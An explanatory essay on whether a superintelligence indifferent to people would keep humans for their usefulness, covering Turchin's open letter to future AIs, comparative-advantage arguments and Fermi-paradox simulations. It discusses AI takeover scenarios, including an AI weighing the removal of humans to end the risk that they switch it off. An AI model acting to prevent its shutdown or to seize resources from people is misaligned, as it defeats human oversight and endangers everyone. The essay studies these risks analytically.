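# Would a Superintelligence Keep Humans Because They Are Useful?

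## The question and where it comes from

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Researchers have long argued about what such a system would do with people. Many expect that it would cause human extinction while pursuing an unrelated goal, unless its builders give it some concern for people. One reply is that the AI would keep humans because they are useful, such as for work, as objects of study or as a reserve against surprises. Whether that reply holds depends on what humans could do for the AI, what resources it would need to keep them, and what else could do the same job.

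### The argument from atoms

The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction by AI, described it to the economist Bryan Caplan in an exchange that Caplan (2016) published. Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI need not hate anyone, but "leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost and a number of foregone paperclips". An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same resources. The AI could use the matter in human bodies, as well as the farmland, water and sunlight that people live on. Caplan rejected both Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden leap in AI capability and his alarm, but agreed with this part of the argument.

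Paperclips stand in for almost any goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. He argued that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would still share some instrumental ones, such as acquiring resources. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking that it had made 32. He added that an agent has less reason to acquire resources if it lacks the technology to gather them easily, or if equally powerful agents have already claimed them.

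Readers of Caplan's post raised an early objection. One thought that dark matter would yield more atoms and energy than people, and another that an indifferent AI would leave for space. Better sources elsewhere do reduce what an AI would give up by sparing humans, but it would still give up something. An optimiser, meaning an agent that picks whichever available action best serves its goal, can use both the asteroids and the Earth, as long as each is worth the effort of taking.

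The question concerns an optimiser that is indifferent to people. An AI that valued human lives for their own sake would need no other reason to protect them, and one that valued human deaths for their own sake might kill even its most productive workers. An indifferent AI would keep humans only if they were worth more to its goal alive than dead. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with people as long as it expects this to produce more digits than destroying them would, and turns against them when it expects the opposite.

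### Turchin's message

Arguments that an AI would need humans were scarce in the literature for a long time. Kaj Sotala looked for them while preparing a survey of proposed answers to AI risk, published as Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Wanted: "The AIs Will Need Humans" Arguments*, he asked readers for help because he had only two sources. One was Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. Sotala set aside the better-known claim that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them, and asked for arguments that killing humans "would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable". One reader cited an interview in which the novelist Vernor Vinge said that an AI could keep humans as a backup, because they would build their way up to advanced AI again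 if all the machines failed.

Alexey Turchin, of the Foundation Science for Life Extension, made the reply most fully in *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), an open letter to future AIs. He posted version 0.7 on 25 November 2017 as an entry for an AI alignment prize and kept revising it. Version 0.79 (Turchin, 2021) dates from September 2021. That month, proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) listed the letter alongside his other plan for survival, which is to record as much data about himself as he can.

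Turchin writes for any future AI, but chiefly for an unfriendly one that he calls "Young AI", which has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. This report distinguishes an early AI, which still needs human industry and which humans can still stop, from a mature AI, for which neither is true. He regards the letter as something to try after every other safeguard has failed, and gives it about a 1 percent chance of making an unsafe AI safer.

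Turchin makes five kinds of appeal in the letter. He tells the AI that obedience is prudent, that it may be living in a simulation, that certain philosophical problems could paralyse it, and that it owes its creators a favour. His fifth point is that an AI gains more by keeping people alive than by using their atoms.

A reader of the 2017 version objected that the letter is weak evidence for its own claims, since humans would plead against extermination whether or not the pleas were true. Turchin answered that some kinds of argument, such as deals and questions, do not depend on his motives. If he offers an AI ten paperclips for his life, his wish to live is evidence that he will hand them over. In the same discussion, he wrote that an AI might reach his conclusions without reading the letter, and that this would be fine. The letter's persuasiveness is therefore a side issue, because a capable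 AI will work out that humans are useful if they really are, and a letter is unlikely to fool it for long if they aren't.

Section 8.1 of the 2021 version lists what humans might be good for:

- **Simulating the past.** The AI may need humans in order to run simulations of human history, from which it would estimate how often AIs like itself arise and what alien AIs it might meet.
- **Work.** Human bodies repair and copy themselves and do complex computation on little energy, which might suit them to jobs such as sorting garbage.
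- **Uses not yet known.** A mature AI may discover a use that an early AI cannot see.
- **Information.** Each person holds unique information, cheap to store and almost impossible to reconstruct.
- **Trade.** The AI could exchange information about humans with alien AIs, or sell humans to a benevolent one.
- **Brains and factory hands.** An early AI could use human brains as a supercomputer and people as factory workers. Later, killing them might cost more than their atoms are worth.
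- **Converging values.** An evolving AI may arrive at values, or a type of mind, similar to the human ones.
- **Components.** The AI could run brain emulations, programs that reproduce particular brains from scans, as parts of itself or as robot brains.

Not all of these are uses of living people. Brain emulations can run after the people they copy have died. If converging values led the AI to care about humans, it would value them for their own sake, whether or not they were useful. Factory workers whom a later AI no longer employs would survive only because removing them was not worth the effort, and Turchin says that they would then be "a form of garbage".

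### Two terms from the list

Turchin's interest in simulating history comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations although the universe is old and large. Each proposed solution has different consequences for an AI about to expand into space. If life hardly ever begins, the AI will find empty galaxies. If civilisations often arise and then destroy themselves, the AI may be heading for the same end. If they are hidden or distant, it will one day face rivals or trading partners. Turchin thinks that a complete solution may require exploring the whole galaxy as well as running many simulations of the past.

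An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of a civilisation's past, detailed enough to include its people. An AI could run many of them to count how often a species like ours produces a superintelligence, and of what kind. Miller and Turchin give this as the reason a paperclip maximiser would simulate civilisations in *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*. Turchin's message also contains a separate idea, that the AI may itself be in a simulation whose owners are testing how it treats humans. That possibility gives the AI a reason to spare people even if it has no use for them.

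### The equation and what it leaves out

Turchin combines his reasons in an expected-utility equation. With one letter for each of his terms, it reads:

U(keeping humans) = S + H + D − R − A

Utility here measures how far an outcome advances the AI's goal, whatever it is, and "expected" means each benefit counts in proportion to its probability.

- **S** is the utility of satisfying the owners of a simulation, in case the AI lives in one.
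- **H** is the utility of the other instrumental uses of humans.
- **D** is the utility of honouring an "acausal deal", an arrangement between parties who cannot communicate and who act on their predictions of each other. In Turchin's version people build the AI and the AI repays them with benevolence.
- **R** is the utility of permanently removing the risks that humans pose, such as the risk that they switch the AI off. The AI forgoes this gain if it lets them live, hence the minus sign.
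- **A** is the utility of human atoms and habitat, which the AI also forgoes.

Turchin writes that the total must stay above zero at every time *t* for humans to survive. He expects R and A to shrink as the AI spreads through space, because people will pose less of a threat to it and it will have plenty of matter elsewhere. H may shrink too. He calls human usefulness "small and speculative", but also puts it at 1 percent or more of the value of everything an AI could command. He claims it will always exceed the shrinking value of the atoms. For usefulness alone to save humans, H would have to exceed R and A without S or D.

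A positive total is not enough to make an optimiser keep humans, however, because it compares keeping them with everything else it could do. Suppose an AI measures value in paperclips. Human workers do a job that adds 100, and their upkeep (the energy, matter, land and attention needed to keep them alive) takes resources that would otherwise have made 10. The workers are therefore worth 90 paperclips to the AI. If a machine can do the same job with resources that would have made only one paperclip, it is worth 99, so the AI gives it the job. The humans then still need upkeep worth 10 paperclips but produce nothing. If no machine can do the job, but the AI could put the workers' resources into a project that adds 150 paperclips, then keeping the workers means giving up 150 paperclips to gain 100, a loss of 50.

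An indifferent AI keeps humans for a job only if the opportunity cost of their upkeep, *c*ₕ, is smaller than both the value of the job, V, and the cost of the best substitute, *c*ₛ, where a substitute is anything else that would do the job equally well. Turchin could fit these conditions into his equation by counting in H only what no substitute supplies at lower cost, and in A the best thing the AI could make from everything humans consume. But then each entry on his list would need an argument that nothing else does the job better. The entry on unique information comes closest to having one. He concedes that nanotechnology could sort garbage at lower cost, adding only that human bodies are themselves a kind of nanotechnology.

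Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that humans would have to be the best way for the AI to get something it wants, not just a workable way. People who think usefulness would protect humans can accept that standard and claim that humans meet it. *What Would Power-Seeking Misaligned AGI Actually Do* compares humans to bees, which people have an incentive to look after because pollination is hard to replace. The comparison holds only as long as what humans provide is also hard to replace.

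### Everyone, a few people, or records

The equation also treats humanity as a single item that the AI either keeps or destroys. Turchin's fifth point is about marginal utility, the value of one more person, which can fall quickly. An AI that wanted to study human biology might learn most of it from a few thousand people and almost nothing from the next billion. "Keeping humans" can therefore mean three different things.

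Keeping humans can mean that everyone now alive survives, that the AI keeps a small group and lets the rest die, or that it stores only records, such as genomes, brain scans and history, from which it might or might not recreate people later. Turchin estimates that a space habitat for all of humanity would take around 100 billion tons of material, a base for a small group several thousand tons or less, and the data a few milligrams of computing matter. An indifferent AI would choose the option that used the fewest resources and still served its purpose.

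Turchin hopes everyone will survive. The "minimal benevolence" he asks of an AI includes preventing human deaths and letting people live as they wish. But he concludes from his equation only that an AI would want to keep "some humans alive", and several of the uses he gives for humans require less than that. The unique information in each person, for example, could be stored after the person had died. He accepts this when he asks, as a fallback, that an AI determined to kill humanity do it reversibly, by freezing brains or at least scanning them.

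### The positions and the points of dispute

Among those who think usefulness would protect humans, some expect an AI to value them as workers. Others expect it to need simulated humans to solve the Fermi paradox. A more cautious argument is that the AI should spare humans in case they prove useful later. This argument relies on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The letter in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) opens with it, assuming that the AI neither loves nor hates people. Yudkowsky and Soares reject all three views because they think a superintelligence would find a better means than humans to almost any end. The four positions differ on how many resources an AI would need to keep humans alive, whether human work could make up for those resources, how long an AI would depend on human labour, and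 whether simulating humans would require living ones.

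## The case that humans would be worth keeping as workers

People who expect an AI to keep humans as workers argue from comparative advantage, and rarely claim that humans would be better than the AI at anything. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another producer would. David Ricardo formalised the idea in 1817, showing that two producers can both gain by trading even if one is better at making everything. A superintelligence that outdid humans at every job might therefore still get more done by leaving some jobs to them.

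### Ricardo's law

Yudkowsky does not think this law would protect anyone from a superintelligence, but he gives a clear example of how it works in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 post on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. In his example, two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, make hotdogs and buns, and Freedonia is faster at both.

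| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Suppose each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 18 hours for the hotdogs and 8 for the buns, or 26 in all. Sylvania needs 30 and 20, or 50 in all. With trade, Freedonia spends 25 hours making 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, while Sylvania spends 45 hours making 45 hotdogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Both countries end up with what they wanted, and Freedonia has saved one hour of work and Sylvania five.

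Trade saves time because the two countries have different opportunity costs. Making one hotdog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as making 1.5. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hotdogs, even though it makes them more slowly than Freedonia, and both countries gain if they trade each hotdog for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns. If Sylvania took twice as long as Freedonia to make each good, both countries would give up 2.25 buns to make a hotdog, and neither could gain by trading.

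The example shows that two producers whose relative costs differ can both do better by trading than by working alone, but it does not compare trade with theft. Freedonia saves an hour by trading. If taking Sylvania's farmland would save it ten hours, a Freedonia indifferent to Sylvania's welfare would do better to take the land. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the colonisation of America, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. The example also leaves out the food that workers need. Yudkowsky calls it an oversimplification to assume that everyone's labour continues to exist whether or not trade pays for it. The law of comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with humans who will be there anyway, but whether it has a reason to keep them there depends on how much their work is worth to it.

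### Scarce computing power

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that human work could stay valuable even if AI became better than people at every conceivable task. He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. The investor still hires the secretary because typing would take time away from his deals. Smith thinks AI faces a similar limit in computing power. Every task an AI does uses some of it, the world has only a finite amount at any moment, and human work needs none.

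Smith illustrates this with an AI that could work as a doctor or an electrical engineer. With one unit of computing power, the AI can see a patient for an hour and produce $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but it could use the same unit to produce $2,000 by doing engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can add by doing something she is worse at.

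Some readers objected that computing power will become very cheap. Smith answers that its opportunity cost won't fall along with the cost of making it, because a richer world will find more valuable things to do with it. That is right as long as there is a better use for the next unit. As the supply grows, however, the AI may run short of $2,000 engineering jobs and have units to spare for medicine. Human doctors could still be useful, but an hour of a doctor's work would be worth only the fifth of a unit of computing power it saved. The value of human work to the AI therefore depends on how scarce computing power is.

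In 2026 the economics website Econlib published a version of the argument that incorporates this point. In this version, wages do fall towards the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker as computing power gets cheaper, but physical limits would slow the fall. The cost of running an AI at the level of GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. By contrast, the spacing of transistors on a chip, now about 48 nanometres, can shrink only about 140-fold before it reaches the width of a carbon atom. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, so a flat chip with transistors packed that much closer in both directions would hold about 20,000 times as many. An AI could also build more chips.

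Smith sees a more serious problem in energy, which both people and AI need. If energy were all it took to make more computing power, he writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". He doubts this will happen, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have hardly changed. This suggests that bottlenecks other than energy make chips expensive. When he reposted the article in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that plentiful, well-paid human work was possible. He also recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

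### Imperfect substitutes

Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025) makes a similar case from economic history. Tabarrok points out that workers have received 50 to 60 percent of economic output for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800. AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) would also compete with workers, but below-average workers have faced better competitors before. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport have made them compete with tens or hundreds of millions of people who are better than them at any job, and their incomes still rose. A professor who works on an assembly line gives up teaching at a university, so the assembly-line job goes to someone who gives up less by taking it.

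Tabarrok expects AI to face limits too, which would leave some work for people. But professors are scarce partly because they take decades to train and can't be copied, while an AI can be copied onto every computer able to run it. Even if comparative advantage guarantees everyone some work, it does not guarantee enough pay to buy food, as one of his readers remarked.

Other readers asked why, if he was right, engines had replaced horses. Tabarrok (2025) replied in *What About The Horses?* that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI is not a perfect substitute for humans. By a perfect substitute, he means one that can replace the other at the same rate in every job. To be a perfect substitute, an AI that did the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics, ten piano teachers and ten economists. This is the case in which Sylvania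 takes exactly twice as long as Freedonia to do everything, so neither gains by specialising.

Tabarrok thinks AI will be much more uneven than this. Computers are better than people at multiplying ten-digit numbers and worse at moving around in the physical world. Even people with and without a college degree are imperfect substitutes for each other. Economists measure how substitutable workers are by the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly employers shift from one kind of worker to another when their relative pay changes. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and just under 2 for high- and low-skilled workers.

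If AI is an imperfect substitute for human workers, more AI makes each person more productive, because a person who takes a job that AIs are relatively bad at frees AIs to do one they are good at. Tabarrok does not claim that this alone would raise wages, since the goods that people make could become so plentiful that their price collapses. *Why humans are probably not headed for the glue factory*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that firms would eventually use only AI if it were a perfect substitute, but that assuming it will become one hides large differences between tasks, industries and workers.

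But an AI doesn't have to be a perfect substitute in this sense to replace people. If it is worth 1,000 human programmers but only two human economists, it is an imperfect substitute by Tabarrok's definition and still better at both jobs. Whether it replaces the economists depends on what it costs to run and what else it could be doing. Tabarrok also accepts that his argument would weaken if robotics advanced greatly while AI's intelligence stagnated, because AI's abilities would then no longer be so uneven, though he considers this unlikely. But a superintelligence could design better robots itself, so its abilities could become more even without any stagnation.

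### AI that nobody owns

Smith and Tabarrok both write about AI that belongs to people. Smith says so explicitly and worries that AI might someday own its means of production. Much of what they predict depends on human ownership. Smith imagines people so rich from AI that they readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. He also expects governments to tax the owners of AI or limit its energy use if people are at risk of starving. Tabarrok expects the owners to spend their gains on things humans provide, such as restaurant service, health care and hand-made luxuries, and thinks the law may keep AI out of some industries.

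An AI that no one controls has no owners who want haircuts, and no government can tax it. It would value human work only as far as the work served its own goal. Even the doctor in Smith's example would lose her job, unless the AI had other human workers it wanted to keep healthy.

The arguments about production would still apply to such an AI. Its computing power would be finite at any moment, so whatever it used on easy jobs would be unavailable for harder ones. Its advantage over humans would probably be larger in some jobs than in others, so human help could free part of its capacity for harder work.

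But an AI that controlled everything could also turn the workers' food, land and energy into more computing power, which human owners are unlikely to do. Smith's argument requires a limit that applies to AI and not to humans, and such an AI could ease that limit by taking resources from humans, as he recognises when he discusses energy. Steve Newman's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* makes the broader objection to Smith that comparative advantage is a model whose simplifying assumptions break down in a world very different from the one it describes.

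### Trading with ants

In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) of the research group AI Impacts makes a case for trade that does not depend on who owns the AI. Grace argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, in reply to the common objection that a powerful AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, dig tunnels, look for leaks or smoke inside walls, and chase other insects off crops. People could not get this work by force, and at most could kill the ants and take their crumbs.

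Grace also estimates whether ants would be worth hiring as cleaners. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar costs around $3, and she allows $5 in case the ants need more to tempt them away from foraging. Judging by how long a colony takes to strip the meat from a carcass, she thinks it could carry off some 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour. If her figures are roughly right, the ants would be worth hiring even by an optimiser's standards, because their work is worth more than their upkeep and a human cleaner would cost more.

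Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want done or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. If ants could understand even one offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, both sides would gain. An AI could make offers like this to people. Grace grants that some of the AI's ideas would be beyond human understanding, but people would need to understand only a few ideas to make a simple bargain. She concludes that humans might not become useless to AI as easily as the comparison with ants suggests, even if AI took all power from them.

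She concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually. She argues only that AI may become very powerful before then, so people could have niche uses for a while.

The main reply to Grace starts from that concession. Even with a shared language, people would hire ants only if nothing else did the work for less. A company that could build ant-sized robots to clean pipes more cheaply, or breed ants that ate less, would have no reason to negotiate with a colony. A superintelligence might be in that company's position for every job a human can do. In the MIRI post, Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell a billionaire a cookie for $77 when the billionaire can buy one for less elsewhere.

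Turchin quotes a Reddit user who hoped that humans would always be better than AI at something, as dogs are better than people at smelling. An AI might then look after humans as people look after working dogs. Dogs show that a species can survive because a more powerful one finds it useful. But people bred dogs from wolves to suit their own purposes, and an AI could do the same to humans.

### The human body and brain

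Human workers would be hard to replace if machines with the same abilities were expensive to build and run. Turchin points to humans' self-repair, reproduction and low energy use. His example of sorting garbage is better than it sounds, because a sorter has to recognise and pick up all kinds of dirty and broken objects, and Tabarrok thinks physical work of this sort is relatively hard for AI.

Humans also already exist. An AI that needed a garbage sorter today could use a person and supply only their upkeep, whereas it would have to build a robot first. Suppose a person's upkeep takes 10 units of resources a year, and a robot takes 100 units to build and 1 a year to run. The robot would use fewer resources overall only if the job lasted more than about eleven years. This advantage of humans would matter most to an AI that was short of time or factories, including an early AI that still relied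 on human labor.

Over a longer period, human bodies would also have to take few resources to maintain and replace. Healing reduces the need for repairs, but it takes time and does not work for every injury. Because humans reproduce, the AI would not need a factory to make them, but a child needs many years of upkeep before becoming a useful worker. Engines replaced most working horses even though horses also heal and reproduce.

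The claim about energy depends on what the AI could build instead. A human body runs on about 100 watts, which is very little for something that can hold a conversation and sort garbage. One response to Tabarrok on LessWrong, under *What about the horses*, raises the possibility of an AI that runs on 10 watts and is better than the best humans at everything. Nobody has shown that such a machine is possible. But a person uses energy even while asleep, and gets it from food, which takes land and far more energy from sunlight to produce than it contains. An AI with plenty of energy could also accept a less efficient machine that worked faster or needed less supervision.

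Turchin's related idea, that an early AI could use human brains as a supercomputer, has the further difficulty that a brain's output is very slow by a computer's standards. A brain receives information through the senses and returns it mostly through speech and movement. The AI would have to give it problems that needed a lot of thought and little exchange of data, or find a way to connect to it directly.

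### Humans as caretakers

Some people think that humans could be useful because they are different from machines, even if they are worse at every job. If an AI runs the same software everywhere, one bug or virus could disable all of it at once, but humans would not fail in the same way. A reader of Smith's article argued that AI systems that learn from each other's papers could pass on each other's mistakes, so human scientists would be a useful safeguard as long as they thought differently. Vinge's idea of keeping humans as a backup relies on the same difference.

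In *Living with AGI*, the blogger funnyfranco (2025), signing as A. Nobody, proposed that humans might survive as caretakers of an AI that cares only about a single task. Funnyfranco expects such an AI to wipe out humanity, and considers serving as its caretakers and last line of defence the one realistic way for people to survive.

The value of a backup is the probability that the AI will need it, multiplied by the probability that it will work and by the value of what it would save. Suppose an AI estimates a one-in-a-million chance that all its machines will fail while its human caretakers survive, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that the caretakers could then restore it. The caretakers are then worth one hundred-millionth of everything the AI stands to lose. For an AI with vast resources, that might be enough to justify keeping a small settlement.

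But the AI could build backup machines that shared none of its usual software or hardware, and seal them off or send them to other planets. To be worth keeping, humans would have to protect the AI against failures that those machines did not cover, and restore it with its old goal. A paperclip maximiser would gain nothing if the survivors rebuilt civilisation and then made an AI with a different goal.

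The AI would therefore need caretakers it could trust. It could raise them to be loyal and content, and watch them closely. But if it kept them because they might think of something its own systems had missed, too much control may take away the independence that made them useful. If it let them stay independent, they might use an emergency to get rid of it. The AI could avoid this conflict by giving them only routine work, such as replacing a part or following written instructions to restart a computer, but the simpler the work, the easier it would be to build a separate machine to do it.

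## The case that an AI would need simulated humans to solve the Fermi paradox

A mature AI that had a machine for every job could still be short of information. It would not know who else lives in the universe, and humans would be its only example of how a technological civilisation begins. Some writers therefore expect an AI to value people as evidence, even if it has no use for them as workers. Their argument has six steps:

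1. An AI that expands through space may meet other AIs, which could be rivals or trading partners.
2. It sees no sign of them, so it has no direct evidence of how common they are or what they want.
3. The only path to a technological civilisation that it knows of is the one humans took.
4. By simulating that path many times with variations, it could learn how often civilisations build superintelligences and what goals those superintelligences have.
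5. The simulations need accurate models of humans.
6. Humans, or detailed data about them, are therefore worth keeping.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that simulated reruns of human history would teach an AI about aliens. The earlier steps establish only that the AI is ignorant, and it might have no good way to learn more.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the AI needs accurate models of humans, because it wants to know about species that are not human. It could already learn a lot about aliens much like people from the one human history it has, and it would learn little about very different ones even from a perfect model of a human. Accuracy helps only if small details of human psychology affect which AI people build, and if similar details matter in other species. Even then, records might serve as well as living people.

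### How the argument developed

An early version of this argument appeared in Sotala's LessWrong thread *Wanted: "The AIs Will Need Humans" Arguments*, which predates his 2015 survey. One reader claimed that many, though not all, kinds of superintelligence would preserve their history and run simulations of it, because their own origins hold clues about what aliens they might meet. The reader thought this would apply even to an AI that wanted only gold atoms.

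Other readers accepted the motive but doubted that it would lead an AI to keep many people, or keep them for long. One expected the research to use only a tiny part of an interstellar civilisation's resources, because each study of possible aliens would reveal less than the last. Another asked why human history would be the best thing to study, since the AI could examine other AIs, which would exist anyway, create new life forms to test its hypotheses, or raise a few humans for experiments. The first reader answered that lost history cannot be replaced. That is a good reason to copy it carefully, but it does not show that an AI would still be learning from it a million years later.

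Turchin makes much the same argument in his letter, and adds that the simulations may be more difficult if the AI destroys humans early on. This is a modest claim, since a superintelligence might be able to run them anyway.

*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) proposes that any alien intelligence needs to solve the Fermi paradox, and could do so by simulating many possible civilisations to see how common each kind is. Humans would be the species under study. The paper calls this a "Fermi Simulation" and cites a 2002 work by the philosopher Barry Dainton for the idea. It also considers that Earth may never have existed outside a computer, and that a non-human intelligence may be testing different starting conditions for evolution. That intelligence would be simulating people without ever having had any to copy. An AI from Earth could presumably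 invent species in the same way, and would then need humans only as one example among many.

The forum essay *Our Reality* gives the fullest account of why a paperclip maximiser would run these simulations. The AI would want to know how much of its resources to devote to its military, and whether it could avoid wars or arrange trades by working out other AIs' values before meeting them. The essay proposes studying the civilisations that build AIs first, because evolution can produce a far smaller range of minds than engineering can. It also predicts that the AI would concentrate on civilisations that arose early in the universe's history, since AIs with a head start will occupy more space and it is more likely to meet them.

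Studying an AI's builders helps predict its goals only if their minds shape those goals. A species that wanted a paperclip maximiser would be easy to predict, but most people who worry about paperclip maximisers expect someone to build one by mistake. If an AI's goal depends mainly on accidents of its training, the simulator has to model the training accurately but could model the trainers in less detail. A reader of *Our Reality* made the related objection that engineers simulate cars and aircraft without tracking every molecule, and that an AI could run many simplified histories, perhaps with no conscious people in them, with the computing power needed for one detailed history.

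### What the simulations would cost

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimated the computing power needed to simulate every human mind in history. He assumed that one brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second and that simulating the surroundings would add little. The simulation needs only enough detail to stop the people in it from noticing anything odd. It can leave out the inside of the Earth, store the stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when someone looks through a microscope.

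Bostrom's total for human history is 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, which seems slightly low. If 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, they have lived about 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds in total, which comes to between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ operations. The difference hardly matters, because Bostrom cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. It could perform all the operations for human history in a microsecond at most using his figures, and in about 15 microseconds using the higher ones.

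An early AI would have far less computing power than this. Bostrom also mentions a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. At one operation per instruction, one such computer would need between 30,000 and 30 million years to simulate human history. The research would therefore have to wait for a mature AI, but an early AI may be the one that decides whether to spare humans, and it would get nothing from the research for a long time.

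Bostrom's estimate covers only human minds. When the simulated people are about to build a superintelligence, the AI running the simulation must either stop it or simulate the superintelligence too, which could take far more computation than simulating everyone who came before it. *Our Reality* favours stopping, partly because a simulated superintelligence might find a way to influence the world outside. But an AI that stops the simulation there never observes the superintelligence's goals, which it wanted to learn about, and has to infer them from what the builders were doing at the time.

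Human history also involves only one species. To see what other species might build, an AI could simulate evolution from 500 million years ago, when the oceans already held many kinds of animals. Very roughly, 10²⁵ neurons are alive on Earth at any moment, most of them in insects, worms and other small creatures. Over 500 million years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that makes about 10⁴¹ neuron-seconds. A detailed model of a neuron takes around 10⁷ operations per simulated second, so one run would need about 10⁴⁸ operations.

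A Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around a star that captures much of its light, might power 10⁴² operations per second. At that speed, one evolutionary run would take a million seconds, or about 12 days. If the swarm were a thousand times slower, a run would take about 32 years. The level of detail affects the time more. If the AI had to simulate the molecules inside each cell, a run could take 10⁵⁷ operations, which would take the swarm some 30 million years at full speed.

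One run would not be enough, because evolution depends heavily on chance. Suppose half of all runs end with a certain kind of AI. After 10,000 runs, which would take the swarm about 320 years, the AI could estimate that proportion to within about one percentage point. Ten times the precision would require a hundred times as many runs and about 32,000 years. The AI could save time by starting more runs from moments when history could easily have gone either way, as another reader of *Our Reality* suggested. But more runs would not correct a mistake they all shared, such as a wrong assumption about how brains evolve.

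By these figures, an AI that controls many stars would have enough computing power for the research. But the simulated people would gain little from it. A planet-sized computer would finish simulating all of human history in microseconds. Turchin and colleagues conclude that the owners of most simulations would end them after modelling the arrival of superhuman AI, or a catastrophe that prevented it. The AI would also have to include the wars and plagues of the past to make the simulations accurate.

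### How much an AI could learn without simulating anyone

Researchers already estimate how common civilisations are without simulating any. They usually start with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to get the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox arises because people use a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it.

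"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example with nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying the nine guesses gives one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding it empty is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if the calculation draws each factor at random from its range, about 21 percent of galaxies come out empty. This is because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny, a possibility left out when only the best guesses are multiplied.

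For the real equation they used the ranges below. The last column shows how an AI might narrow each one.

| Factor | Range | How an AI might narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | Astronomy |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | Astronomy |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | 0.1 to 1 | Astronomy |
| Share of those where life begins | Almost 0 to 1 | Chemistry, or a search for other life |
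| Share of those that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 | Simulated evolution |
| Share of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 | Simulated history |
| Years a detectable civilisation lasts | 100 to 10 billion | Simulated history |

With these ranges, Sandberg and colleagues find a 52 percent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. When they account for the fact that nobody has seen any aliens, the chances rise to 53 to 99.6 percent for the galaxy and 39 to 85 percent for the observable universe. The results vary because the failure to pick up radio signals from nearby stars raises the chances only a little, while the absence of any settlement in the galaxy raises them a lot.

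Most of the uncertainty comes from the origin of life, which happened billions of years before humans existed. The rate at which life begins could plausibly vary by dozens of orders of magnitude. Even when the researchers set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, they found a 41 percent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 32 percent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. An AI could therefore learn from simulations exactly how often intelligent species survive and remain almost as unsure as before whether any others exist. The width of that range is a judgement, and a mature AI might know enough chemistry to narrow it, but it would not need humans to do so.

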